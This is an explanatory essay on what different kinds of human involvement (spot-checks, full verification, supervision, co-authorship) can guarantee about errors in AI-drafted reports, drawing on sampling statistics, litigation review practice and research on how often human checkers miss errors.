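# What human involvement guarantees about the quality of AI output

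## What are the kinds of human involvement, and what could each guarantee?

Hospitals, public agencies and companies use AI systems to write documents that other people act on, such as clinical notes, benefit decisions and financial records. The systems make mistakes, and organisations commonly respond to concerns about this by saying that a person was involved. That person may have checked every page against the evidence, checked one page in ten, started the system and watched for problems, or written half of the text. How many mistakes remain, and who is accountable for them, depends on which of these the person did.

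To compare the kinds of involvement numerically, suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 reports, each about a different client. Fifty of them contain a serious error, meaning one that could lead someone using the report to a wrong decision. The error rate before anybody checks, q, is therefore 5%.

Real tools have produced similar figures. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost et al., 2026) followed 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, for two months in 2024. The physicians scored 356 of the 7,545 notes it drafted and found 19 (5.3%) with an error that risked serious harm if left uncorrected. This figure is rough because the physicians were volunteers judging notes of their own visits, and most scored fewer notes than the project team had asked for.

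### Four kinds of involvement

In spot-checking, a person checks a sample of the reports and leaves the rest unread. Suppose the person draws 100 of 1,000 reports at random, compares each with its source documents and corrects any errors. The resulting record lists the 100 report numbers, how the person drew them and a finding for each, but contains nothing about the other 900.

Full verification means that a person checks all 1,000 reports against evidence before anyone uses them. The checker needs evidence because a wrong dose or date reads as smoothly as a right one, and someone who reads only for sense will pass it. Done properly, full verification leaves an entry for every report, listing the sources the checker consulted and the changes they made.

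A person who supervises the process sets, watches, approves or stops the AI's steps. The supervisor might write the instructions, decide which databases the system may consult, test the system on old cases, and halt the run when something looks wrong. Afterwards, the instructions, test results and a log of approvals and stops remain, but the supervisor may never have opened a particular report the system produced.

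In co-authorship, the person and the AI each contribute some of the content and make some of the choices in each report. A caseworker might interview the client and decide the conclusion while the AI drafts the background. Notes, drafts and a revision history can show who contributed what, if somebody keeps them.

One workplace can have several kinds of human involvement at once. At Davis, physicians were supposed to review and approve every note, which is nominally full verification, and the 356 scored notes were an additional spot-check. Among 960 notes with usable editing data, physicians left 143 (14.9%) unchanged. They may not have read those notes, or the notes may have needed no changes, since 68% of the scored notes raised no quality concern. An edit log can't distinguish between these explanations, but a record of what the physician compared each note with could.

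### Why "human in the loop" names none of them

Organisations seldom use these four names. They tend to say that there is a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces this phrase to three separate traditions. In aviation, the human had to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorised consequential actions. In machine learning, the human's responses were used to train the model further.

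Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, find that "human in the loop" is used both for an annotator who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose reserving the term for a "gate", a person whose contribution the process needs to produce any output. They call a person who can intervene, but whose contribution isn't needed, a "switch", and describe that person as "on" the loop.

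The stricter definition is an improvement, but it doesn't match the division into four kinds. A clerk who must click "approve" on each of the 1,000 reports, and does so without reading any, is a gate and therefore in the loop. Baum and Laux accept this and deny only that such a clerk is an overseer. A specialist who reads 100 reports closely a week after they went out, and adjusts the system accordingly, is not in the loop. The definition establishes whether the process can run without the person, but not how many reports the person opened or what evidence they had available.

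Some reasons for including a person have little to do with errors. *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), lists justificatory, dignitary and accountability roles alongside error correction among the possible roles. A clerk who catches no errors may still fill a dignitary role, because a client may reasonably want a human to take part in the decision. Problems arise when people assume a decision is accurate because a human was involved. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reviews evidence that people are more comfortable with AI decisions when a human takes part, and warns that this trust can grow even when the human doesn't improve the decisions.

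*From authoring to editing* argues that relying on human review of medical notes assumes both that the reviewer is competent at reviewing and that the review actually happens. It argues that published evaluations of AI scribes mostly measure time and workload and address neither assumption.

### Four things "guarantee" can mean

Consider the client whose report is number 617. An organisation might offer this client four quite different assurances.

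Checking a random sample can put a bound on a batch's error rate, for example that at most 8% of 1,000 reports contain a serious error. The confidence level depends on the sample's size. The bound helps a manager decide whether to keep the system, but a client who receives one of the reports learns only the odds that it contains a serious error.

Assurance about a single item, here report 617, would serve the client better, but it requires that somebody examined that report. Full verification gives this assurance for every report. Co-authorship can give it for the parts the human author knows first-hand, and a spot-check gives it only for the reports in the sample. Even then, the assurance is only a probability, because checkers miss things.

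Third, supervising the process can provide assurance about how the work was made, namely that the system consulted only approved sources, that it passed its tests, and that a person with authority to stop it was watching. A good process should make errors rarer, but the organisation can learn how much rarer only by examining results.

Last, the organisation can name a person who must answer for the report. Naming someone does not change the text, and any of the four kinds of involvement can happen with or without it. European rules on AI-generated content treat human review and editorial responsibility as separate requirements. According to the European Commission, text on matters of public interest is exempt from a labelling duty only if it meets both. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* reports that signatories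 of the related code also commit to having a policy for human review or editorial control before publication and a natural or legal person who holds editorial responsibility.

### Errors that escape a full check

Two numbers describe a checker. The detection rate, d, is the share of erroneous reports that the checker catches. The false correction rate, f, is the share of sound reports that the checker wrongly changes or rejects. Together with q they give the share of reports that are wrong when somebody uses them:

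escaped errors = q(1 − d) + (1 − q)f

The first term counts errors the checker missed. Lijo (2026) uses only this term in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, assuming that a repaired draft is sound. The second term counts errors the checker introduced. It is worth keeping because human oversight can itself add inaccuracies and biases, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also notes that a realistic model may have to include errors introduced during review.

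Suppose the person verifying all 1,000 reports has a detection rate of 70% and a false correction rate of 1%. These are round numbers for illustration, and measured rates vary widely. The checker catches 35 of the 50 erroneous reports and misses 15, which is 1.5% of the batch. The checker also introduces errors into an average of 9.5 of the 950 sound reports, another 0.95%. About 2.5% of the reports are wrong at the end. Full verification has roughly halved the error rate, but the checker introduced almost two in five of the remaining errors.

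The reports that the checker left alone are now wrong about 1.6% of the time (15 out of 955.5). Those the checker altered are wrong about 21% of the time (9.5 out of 44.5), even if every genuine repair was perfect, so a second check of the altered reports would be worthwhile. The formula also slightly overstates the harm, since it counts every false correction as damage. If the checker sends back a correct report and it returns still correct, the mistake has only wasted time.

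Checking lowers the error rate only while qd is larger than (1 − q)f. With the same checker, the two are equal when q is about 1.4%. If a better AI errs in only 1% of reports, the checked batch will contain more errors than the unchecked one. Whether real checkers behave like this depends on whether f stays the same as the AI improves, and a checker who changes only what the evidence contradicts could keep f very low. The possibility does have some empirical support. In-Mind summarises research in which human involvement tended to reduce the accuracy of AI-based decisions.

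### Errors that leave no trace

The quantity d can look like a measure of diligence because, in Lijo's model, more checking always raises the chance of finding an error. The chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an existing error. If κ is five minutes, six minutes of checking finds 70% of errors and fifteen minutes finds 95%.

The model assumes that the checker could find the error by looking. Suppose a report correctly gives the income recorded in a client's file, but the client has a second job that the file doesn't mention. The checker won't find the error by rereading the report and the file, however long they spend. In Lijo's terms, κ is infinite and d is zero for any V. In practice, d is only near zero, because a checker may have a lucky hunch.

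*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) builds this limit into a simulation of checks on US food assistance payments. An AI model reads each case file before payment and flags discrepancies for staff. The simulation assumes the model has an 80% chance of flagging an error visible in the file, such as a wage mistyped from a pay slip, and no chance of flagging income the applicant never disclosed. In the simulated results for Massachusetts, the AI-based review had no detectable errors left to find while the state's payment error rate was still above 6%, the level at which states must start sharing the cost of benefits. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, this review alone brought 19 below it. Under other assumptions about which kinds of error the AI could detect, the number ranged from 14 to 27.

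The checker there is an AI, but a person reading only the same file would face the same limit. The auditors whose findings supplied the data do catch undisclosed income, because they interview recipients again and collect new information. The most common fault the Davis physicians reported was an omission, in 64 of the 356 notes. They could similarly notice what was missing because they had been in the room, while a colleague with only the note would have had little chance of noticing it.

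The overall detection rate, d, is the share of errors visible to the checker multiplied by the share of those that the checker catches. If 10 of the 50 errors are invisible to the checker, d cannot exceed 80% however long the checker works, and reaching 70% means catching 35 of the remaining 40. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar condition for human oversight, saying that the human must be able to "independently see into the loop".

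### What a spot-check removes

A random 100 of the 1,000 reports will contain about five of the errors. If the person finds and repairs all five, 45 remain, or 4.5% of the batch. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from an engineering handbook, gives the general formula for the share of defects left after inspection: p_a × p × (N − n)/N, where p is the share of defects before inspection, N is the size of the batch, n is the size of the sample and p_a is the chance that the batch passes. With p = 5%, N = 1,000, n = 100 and p_a = 1, the result is 4.5%. In the factory scheme behind the formula, a batch that fails is inspected in full, and most of the improvement comes from these full inspections. A spot-check without this rule repairs only the errors found in the sample.

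The 4.5% also flatters the spot-check, since it assumes a perfect reader. The comparison is fairer with the same fallible person in both roles.

| 1,000 reports, 50 with a serious error | Original errors left | Errors introduced | Share wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 50 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Spot-check of 100, perfect reader | 45 | 0 | 4.5% |
| Spot-check of 100, d = 70%, f = 1% | 46.5 | 0.95 | 4.7% |
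| Full verification, d = 70%, f = 1% | 15 | 9.5 | 2.5% |

Reviewing a random tenth of the reports yields, on average, a tenth of the improvement that reviewing all of them would, and the unread reports do not improve. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the error rate among unreviewed items as q(1 − R)/(1 − b), where q is the error rate among all items before review, b is the share of items reviewed, and R is the share of all errors that fall among the reviewed items. A random tenth of the reports contains, on average, a tenth of the errors, so R equals b and the error rate among the other 900 stays at 5%.

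Using a risk score to choose the reports changes this. If the score picks out 100 reports that contain half of all the errors, the error rate among the remaining 900 falls to about 2.8%. But the error rate among those 100 would badly overstate the rate for the whole batch, because they were picked for looking suspicious.

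## What does checking a sample say about the rest?

Spot-checking 100 reports in a batch of 1,000 removes few of the batch's errors, so the main reason to do it is to learn about the 900 that nobody read. How much the checker learns depends more on the sample's size than on the fraction of the batch it covers, and it depends heavily on how the checker chose the sample.

### What a clean sample supports

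Suppose a checker who never misses an error reads 100 random reports from a batch and finds nothing wrong. The rest of the batch could still contain errors. If a share p of the reports is wrong, a random report is sound with probability 1 − p, and n random reports are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. At an error rate of 5%, a sample of 100 would be clean only 0.6% of the time, so a manager who sees a clean sample can reasonably rule out a rate of 5%. At an error rate of 1%, the sample would be clean 37% of the time, so the manager can't rule out a rate of 1%.

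Statisticians usually put the cut-off at a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest error rate that a clean sample fails to rule out:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 2.95% for 100 clean reports, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound for n clean reports is close to 3/n, a shortcut called the "rule of three". *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety, where regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

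Such a bound is usually labelled "95% confidence", and the 95% describes the method. If a batch's error rate is above the bound, a sample from it will come back clean less than one time in 20. Working out a probability for one particular batch would also require a prior view of how good the system is. The bound is also a poor estimate of the error rate. Twenty clean reports give a bound of 14%, but they are no reason to think that 14% of the batch is wrong.

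The formula assumes a very large batch, but batch size changes the result little. For exactly 1,000 reports, a clean sample of 100 could leave up to 28 errors, or 2.8%. Rules that fix a percentage to check can therefore mislead. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) tells students that spot-checking a 25% stratified sample is enough for most research purposes when an AI tool extracts data directly from papers. If that quarter is treated as a simple random sample, a clean sample from 40 extracted items could leave up to nine errors, or 22.5% of the items. With 4,000 items, up to ten errors could remain, or 0.25%, so the maximum error rate under the same rule differs by a factor of 90.

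### When the sample contains errors

If the checker finds five errors in 100 reports, the best estimate of the error rate is 5%, with an exact 95% interval of about 1.6% to 11.3%. If the true rate were 1.6%, a sample of 100 would contain five or more errors only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 11.3%, five or fewer would be just as rare. In a batch of 1,000 reports, the interval corresponds to about 16 to 113 wrong ones. A table of exact intervals from McGill University gives 3.5% to 15.2% for eight errors in 100. The two ranges overlap so much that a manager who finds five errors from one system and eight from another has little reason to prefer the first.

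Online calculators often recommend checking about 385 items, which is enough to measure a share to within five percentage points even in the worst case, a share near 50%. For an error rate near 5%, that margin runs from about zero to about 10%. McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, argue for setting the margin relative to the size of the rate. Measuring a 5% error rate to within one point requires checking about 650 of the 1,000 reports, which is so many that the checker might as well read them all.

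### Acceptance sampling

Factories have long used small samples to decide whether to accept or reject a whole lot. Estimating the lot's quality is secondary, so a sample can be useful even if it is too small to measure that quality well. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* traces the method's first use to the American military's testing of bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but shipping them untested risked failures in battle. Harold Dodge, one of the engineers who popularised the method, proposed judging each lot by a random sample drawn from it.

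An example elsewhere in the NIST handbook uses lots of 10,000 items. The inspector examines 52 and accepts the lot if no more than three are defective. Otherwise, the inspector examines every item and replaces the defective ones. The results depend on what share of the lot was defective to begin with.

| Defects before inspection | Chance the lot passes | Average defects afterwards | Average number inspected |
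|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% | 1.0% | 70 |
| 3% | 93% | 2.8% | 753 |
| 6% | 62% | 3.7% | 3,836 |
| 9% | 30% | 2.7% | 7,012 |
| 12% | 11.5% | 1.4% | 8,854 |

The worst outcome, 3.7%, comes from mediocre lots, because they pass most of the time. Very bad lots come out cleaner than mediocre ones, since nearly all of them fail and get fully inspected.

The 1,000 AI-drafted reports could go through a similar scheme. The checker reads 100 and releases the batch if at most two contain a serious error; otherwise, the checker reads the rest. If 50 of the 1,000 reports contain serious errors, the batch passes on the sample alone about 11% of the time. The average error rate afterwards is about 0.5%, compared with 4.5% for a spot-check that never leads to a full check. But the checker reads 905 reports on average, so the sample mainly determines when a full check is needed. *Attribute Sampling Plans*,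 a textbook chapter that extends these methods to billing records and office work, notes that a company can be sure of every item only by inspecting every item. Even then, the inspector must not miss any errors.

An organisation can't ignore a failed sample. If it keeps drawing new samples until one comes out clean and reports only that one, the 95% confidence no longer holds. A batch with 3% errors yields a clean sample of 100 about one time in 20, but drawing five such samples gives about a 22% chance of at least one clean result. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 article on validating AI in litigation, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues recommend recording the failure and the repair, then repeating the validation on the affected documents.

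### How to choose the sample

All of these bounds depend on random selection, but checkers often read whatever is convenient, such as the first 100 reports of the week or the short ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for what such checks establish without any assumption about selection. If somebody reads 100 of 1,000 reports and finds five errors, the batch contains between five and 905 errors, a rate of 0.5% to 90.5%, because the unread reports could all be right or all be wrong. Random selection would make the extremes of that range implausible, whereas reading another 50 convenient reports would barely narrow the range.

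A random sample can give some reports a higher chance of selection than others. In a stratified sample, the checker divides the batch into groups, draws randomly within each, and weights each group's result by its size. The earlier risk score puts 25 of the 50 errors in a high-risk group of 100 reports and leaves 25 among the other 900. If the checker reads 50 reports from each group, they will find, on average, about 12.5 errors in the first and 1.4 in the second. Pooling the results gives an error rate of 13.9%, nearly three times the true rate. Weighting them gives the correct 5% (0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 2.8%).

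Using the risk score lets the checker repair about 14 errors instead of five, but the margin of error here is almost the same as for a simple random sample of 100. An organisation can therefore concentrate on suspicious reports and still get an unbiased estimate, provided it also checks a random sample of the others. If it checks only the suspicious ones, it learns nothing about the 900.

Choi and colleagues tested stratified sampling, in which a model's answers are grouped by the confidence score it gave each one and some from every group are checked. The scores were often badly inflated, but this doesn't invalidate the method, because it uses them only to form groups. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, GPT-5.5 got 80.54% right. The researchers simulated thousands of audits in which a person checked only 200 of its 8,000 answers. When they divided the checks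 equally among the groups, the typical error in the accuracy estimate was 4.56 percentage points. Dividing the checks in proportion to group size cut it to 2.46. A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, and would need about 50 more checks to match the proportional design. Equal division was less accurate than not grouping the answers at all.

### When the checker misses errors

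Every number so far was calculated as if the checker never makes a mistake. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, says that anyone who reads "no adverse events" in a trial should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. The same question applies when a checker finds no errors in a sample of reports.

If a share p of reports contain errors and the checker catches only 70% of them, the chance that a random report looks clean is 1 − 0.7p. A hundred clean-looking reports then show, with 95% confidence, that 0.7p is at most 2.95%, so p is at most about 4.2%. If the checker cannot see an error at all, such as income missing from the client's file, no number of clean checks gives any bound. Imperfect checking also weakens acceptance sampling. Under the scheme that releases a batch if a sample of 100 has at most two errors, a checker who catches 70% of errors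 and raises no false alarms would pass the batch with 50 errors about three times in ten, up from one in ten.

Checkers also flag sound reports. With a detection rate d (which statisticians call sensitivity) and a false correction rate f (one minus the specificity), the share of reports that the checker flags is r = dq + f(1 − q). Solving for the true error rate gives:

q = (r − f) / (d − f)

Suppose the checker flags five reports in 100, with d = 70% and f = 1%. The corrected estimate is (5% − 1%) / 69%, or 5.8%. Applying the same correction to the ends of the exact interval widens it from 1.6–11.3% to about 0.9–14.9%. As d gets closer to f, the checker's flags carry less information and the interval widens further. If the two are equal, the checker flags sound and faulty reports at the same rate, and the formula gives no estimate because it divides by zero.

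An organisation seldom knows d and f. With one judgment per report, it observes only r, and many combinations of error rate, d and f produce the same r. A flag rate of 4.45% fits an error rate of 5% with d = 70% and f = 1%. It also fits an error rate of 8.9% with d = 50% and no false alarms, or a flawless batch with a checker who wrongly flags 4.45% of it. Reading more reports gives a more precise estimate of r but doesn't show which of these is true. Choi and colleagues point out that identifying the true error rate requires something more, such as repeated judgments of the same items, a set of cases that experts have already settled, or an assumption about the checker.

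Settled cases give only an estimate, often a rough one, of d, the share of errors a checker catches. If a checker catches 14 of 20 known errors, the 95% interval for d runs from 46% to 88%. At the lower end, if the checker finds no errors in 100 reports, the upper bound on the error rate is about 6.5%, more than twice the 3% given by the rule of three.

### What an AI judge saves

Human checks are expensive, so organisations increasingly have a second AI model judge the first one's output. The judge can read the whole batch, and people then spend their time measuring how often the judge is wrong. Choi and colleagues worked out when this needs fewer human checks than reading a random sample directly. In this section's terms, with d and f now describing the AI judge, the ratio of human checks without the judge to human checks with it is at best:

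q(1 − q)(d − f)² / [(1 − q)√(f(1 − f)) + q√(d(1 − d))]²

A ratio above one means the judge saves human work. For a batch with 5% errors, a judge with d = 70% and f = 1% has a ratio of 1.64, which saves about 39% of that work. If f is 2% instead, the ratio drops to 0.90, and using the judge requires more human checks than working without it. False alarms matter this much because sound reports outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1.

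The researchers had eight models judge each other's answers, making 56 pairs. On MMLU-Pro, only six pairs had a ratio above one. The best, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, reached 1.45, which would cut human checks by about 31%. On a second benchmark, with questions about images, no pair reduced the number of human checks. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but its ratio was 0.25, so the organisation would need four times as many human checks. A judge that accepted all of GPT-5.5's answers would be right about 80% of the time without detecting any errors.

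Even the six favourable results are optimistic. Measuring d requires answers already known to be wrong, and the calculation leaves out the work of finding them. When the researchers included the price of running the judge, they found that using it saved money only if each human check cost more than about $0.09 for the best of the six pairs and $21.55 for the worst. They also used multiple-choice questions, which have clear right and wrong answers. People are more likely to disagree about a clinical note or benefit report, so human checks of those are less reliable.

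### How lawyers test what nobody read

Lawyers have argued about samples of unread material for over a decade. In American civil litigation, each side must hand over the documents the other validly requests, and a large case can involve millions of files. Software ranks or sorts the files, people read some of them, and the rest are discarded. Lawyers judge the process by its recall, the share of all relevant documents that it found. They often estimate recall with an elusion test, in which reviewers read a random sample of the discards and count the relevant documents in it.

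ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR* works through an example. (ACEDS is a professional association, and TAR is technology-assisted review, the trade's name for this use of software.) Reviewers sample 383 of 100,000 discarded documents and find five that are relevant. The 95% interval for missed documents is 0.4% to 3% of the discards, or 400 to 3,000 documents. If the review found 30,000 relevant documents, its recall is between 91% and 99%. If it found only 4,000, its recall is between 57% and 91%, because the same number of missed documents is a much larger share of all the relevant ones.

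The sample size of 383 comes from the calculators' usual margin of five points. ACEDS recommends working backwards from the recall the lawyers need. To claim recall of at least 75% after finding 4,000 relevant documents, they can have missed at most 1,333, or 1.33% of the discards. A sample of 1,078 discards containing no more than seven relevant documents would support that claim.

When little of the material is relevant, this is hard even with large samples. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, several of whom work for the software company Relativity, reviewers read 1,500 discards and find ten relevant documents, a rate of 0.67%. The estimated recall is 67%, with a range from 41% to 83%. Even this range is calculated as if the total number of relevant documents were known, though that number came from an earlier sample. Ahmadia and colleagues also correct a popular misreading of the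 385 rule. The sample must contain about 385 relevant documents to measure recall to within five points, so if 2% of the collection is relevant, reviewers would have to read about 19,250 documents.

A larger elusion sample doesn't catch reviewers' mistakes in the documents they read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, whose author has advised plaintiffs in several large cases, points out that the test covers only the unread documents and assumes that reviewers sorted the rest correctly. In the article's hypothetical collection of five million documents, reviewers marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and left four million unread. If a sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 of them are relevant, estimated recall is 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. But if samples of the other two groups show that 10% of the documents marked relevant are irrelevant and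 40% of those marked irrelevant are relevant, estimated recall falls to 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%.

It is extreme to assume that 40% of the documents marked irrelevant are relevant, but real reviews have produced large gaps too. ACEDS cites a 2024 comparison by Maura Grossman and four colleagues in which elusion samples gave recall estimates of 94% and 40%, while fuller sampling gave 65% and 24% respectively. In litigation over assaults on Uber passengers and over insulin prices, judges rejected plans to rely on elusion samples alone and also required samples of the documents that people had read. Ahmadia and colleagues, writing from the vendor's side, similarly recommend for most cases a single random sample of the whole collection, read by people who don't know how the review classified each document.

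In a study that the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026, researchers ran two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt, according to Cameron in *Gen AI TAR*. In one, 24 people worked with software that learned from their decisions. In the other, a generative AI tool classified the documents using a lawyer's instructions. The human team's elusion test found no relevant documents in a sample of the unreviewed discards, so the team reported a recall of 100%. A random sample of the whole collection put recall at 64%. Reviewers had seen most of the missed documents and marked them irrelevant, and an elusion test doesn't sample documents that have already been reviewed.

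The generative AI tool had a recall of 88% but flagged more irrelevant documents, and it took 18 hours of one lawyer's time against 1,123 hours for the team. Keeling, one of the study's authors, says in *Results Are In* that they chose a deliberately difficult set of documents. That account is on the website of Relativity, which makes the tool. The size of the gap in recall is uncertain because the random sample of 1,000 documents contained only 73 that the study's expert considered relevant. The 95% intervals are roughly 78% to 93% for the AI and 53% to 74% for the team. These don't overlap, so the AI's lead on this collection looks real.

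The expert was also an imperfect checker. When the researchers showed him the AI's reasons in 151 cases where the two disagreed, he changed ten documents from irrelevant to relevant. If those changes were right, his first reading had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or about 12%. Cameron objects that no second expert judged whether the AI had corrected him or only persuaded him, and that nobody rechecked the documents he had marked relevant. Both recall figures measure agreement with one man's first reading, which is the problem of the single noisy label. The law firm Winston & Strawn, in its 2026 outlook *Guardrails Before Greenlights*, found no legal authority declaring it reasonable to let generative AI decide which documents are relevant.

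### Faults that a good sample can miss

A small random sample will probably miss errors that are rare but very harmful. If one report in 10,000 contains a fault that could kill somebody, a random sample of 100 will include such a report about 1% of the time. A reviewer would have to check about 30,000 reports to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Finding no faults in a sample of 100 bounds their rate at 3%, as it does for any other error, but that limit is too high to be reassuring when the fault could be fatal.

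A bound also applies only to the batch the sample came from. *Attribute Sampling Plans* defines a batch as material that accumulated under conditions "considered uniform for sampling purposes". With an AI system, those conditions can change suddenly, when the vendor updates the model or a new kind of client arrives. Ahmadia and colleagues advise lawyers who use generative AI to test their instructions on about 1,000 random documents before the full run, and to consider testing again if the instructions, the model or the mix of documents changes. An organisation that checked 299 reports in March and found them all clean can't apply the 1% bound to reports that a different model wrote in June.

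When errors cluster, a bound on the error rate for the whole batch can hide a group for whom the system always fails. Suppose a batch of 1,000 reports includes 20 about self-employed clients, and the system gets all 20 wrong. A random sample of 100 will miss all of them about 12% of the time, leaving the checker with no sign of the problem. If the checker sampled that group separately, the first report would reveal the fault.

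Clustering also weakens samples that take several reports from the same source. Suppose a bad template spoils every report written on a given day, and the checker reads ten reports from each of ten random days. The ten reports from one day are either all sound or all wrong, so the checker learns nothing more after reading the first. The 100 reports therefore count as only ten observations, and if all are clean, the bound on the share of bad days is 26%.

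## How many errors do people find when they check everything?

Checking every report includes those that a sample would skip, but the number of errors found still depends on d, the share of errors that the checker catches. The examples so far have mostly assumed that d is 70%. To measure d, researchers plant known errors in a piece of work, give it to people who normally look for faults, and count how many of the errors they report. The checkers in these studies had no AI answer to sway their judgment.

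### What checkers find when someone has planted the errors

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent the same three test papers to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. The researchers had inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each paper. Reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Training some of the reviewers between papers, face to face or with a self-study package, made little difference. Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and found that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports similar detection rates, between a quarter and a third, in other controlled trials. A checker who detected 30% of errors and read all 1,000 AI-drafted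 reports would leave 35 of the 50 serious errors in place.

The reviewers were probably not skimming, since *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports an average of nearly two hours per review in a trial of training for BMJ reviewers. But peer review differs from full verification, because reviewers usually see a finished paper without the data behind it. Schroter and colleagues counted only the errors that reviewers reported, so any error a reviewer noticed but didn't mention counted as missed. Reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than the others, which suggests that they didn't stop listing faults once they had decided to reject a paper. Over 60% of them identified biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, compared with under 40% of the other reviewers.

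Software teams use a similar check: a colleague reads each code change before it goes live. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 developers to review about 140 lines of code containing one security flaw and one ordinary bug. For 80 of them, the security flaw was SQL injection, a well-known weakness that lets an attacker send commands to a database, and 52 (65%) found it. The other 66 reviewed code with a less familiar flaw that had the same root cause. The program accepted a quantity without checking it, so a user could gain by entering a negative number. Only 14 (21%) found that flaw.

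The researchers then told the 80 developers who had missed their flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, and invited them to look again. Twenty found it and 60 still didn't. Some of those who missed the quantity flaw said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

Instructions can matter as much as the type of error. In a later experiment, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (*Less is More*, 2022) gave 150 developers code with two security flaws. Of the 33 who received no special instructions, one noticed that the program exposed sensitive data in its error messages, and seven noticed that it protected passwords with an outdated method. Among developers asked to look for security problems, 46% found the first flaw and 61% found the second. Adding a checklist, even one tailored to the two flaws, didn't significantly improve these rates. Several of the developers without special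 instructions said they had focused on other aspects of the code, and three said that finding the password flaw wasn't their responsibility.

Detection rates in these two experiments ranged from 3% to 65%, although most participants were experienced developers. An organisation therefore can't assume a particular detection rate just because a qualified person checked everything. It would also have to know what the checker was looking for and what kinds of error the work contained.

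### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 by asking people to search for targets in cluttered images, somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

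Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the test with 20 young adults, who looked for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Images containing a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | False alarms, no corrections | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
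| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people often see the rare target but have already pressed "absent" out of habit. If so, the effect should matter little to someone who reads slowly and can go back. But only ten people in the study could correct their answers, which is too few to rule out that the rise from 4% to 10% was a real effect.

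Later research suggests that habit isn't the whole explanation. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people can still tell them from other items about as well, but are more reluctant to report one. The shift was large, but the published average may be too high because smaller studies tended to report bigger effects. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to lapses of attention.

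Professionals show the effect too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session, where half the cases were cancers. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work and 12% of the same cancers in the session. People may concentrate harder in a special session, so rarity might not explain the whole gap. Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 laboratory study in which rarity had no significant effect on how accurately people read medical images.

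A particular kind of error can be rare even when errors in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In a batch of reports with a 5% error rate, a checker might therefore catch most wrong dates, which turn up every day, but miss most instances of a fault that turns up once in a thousand reports.

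### What happens to the detection rate as the AI improves

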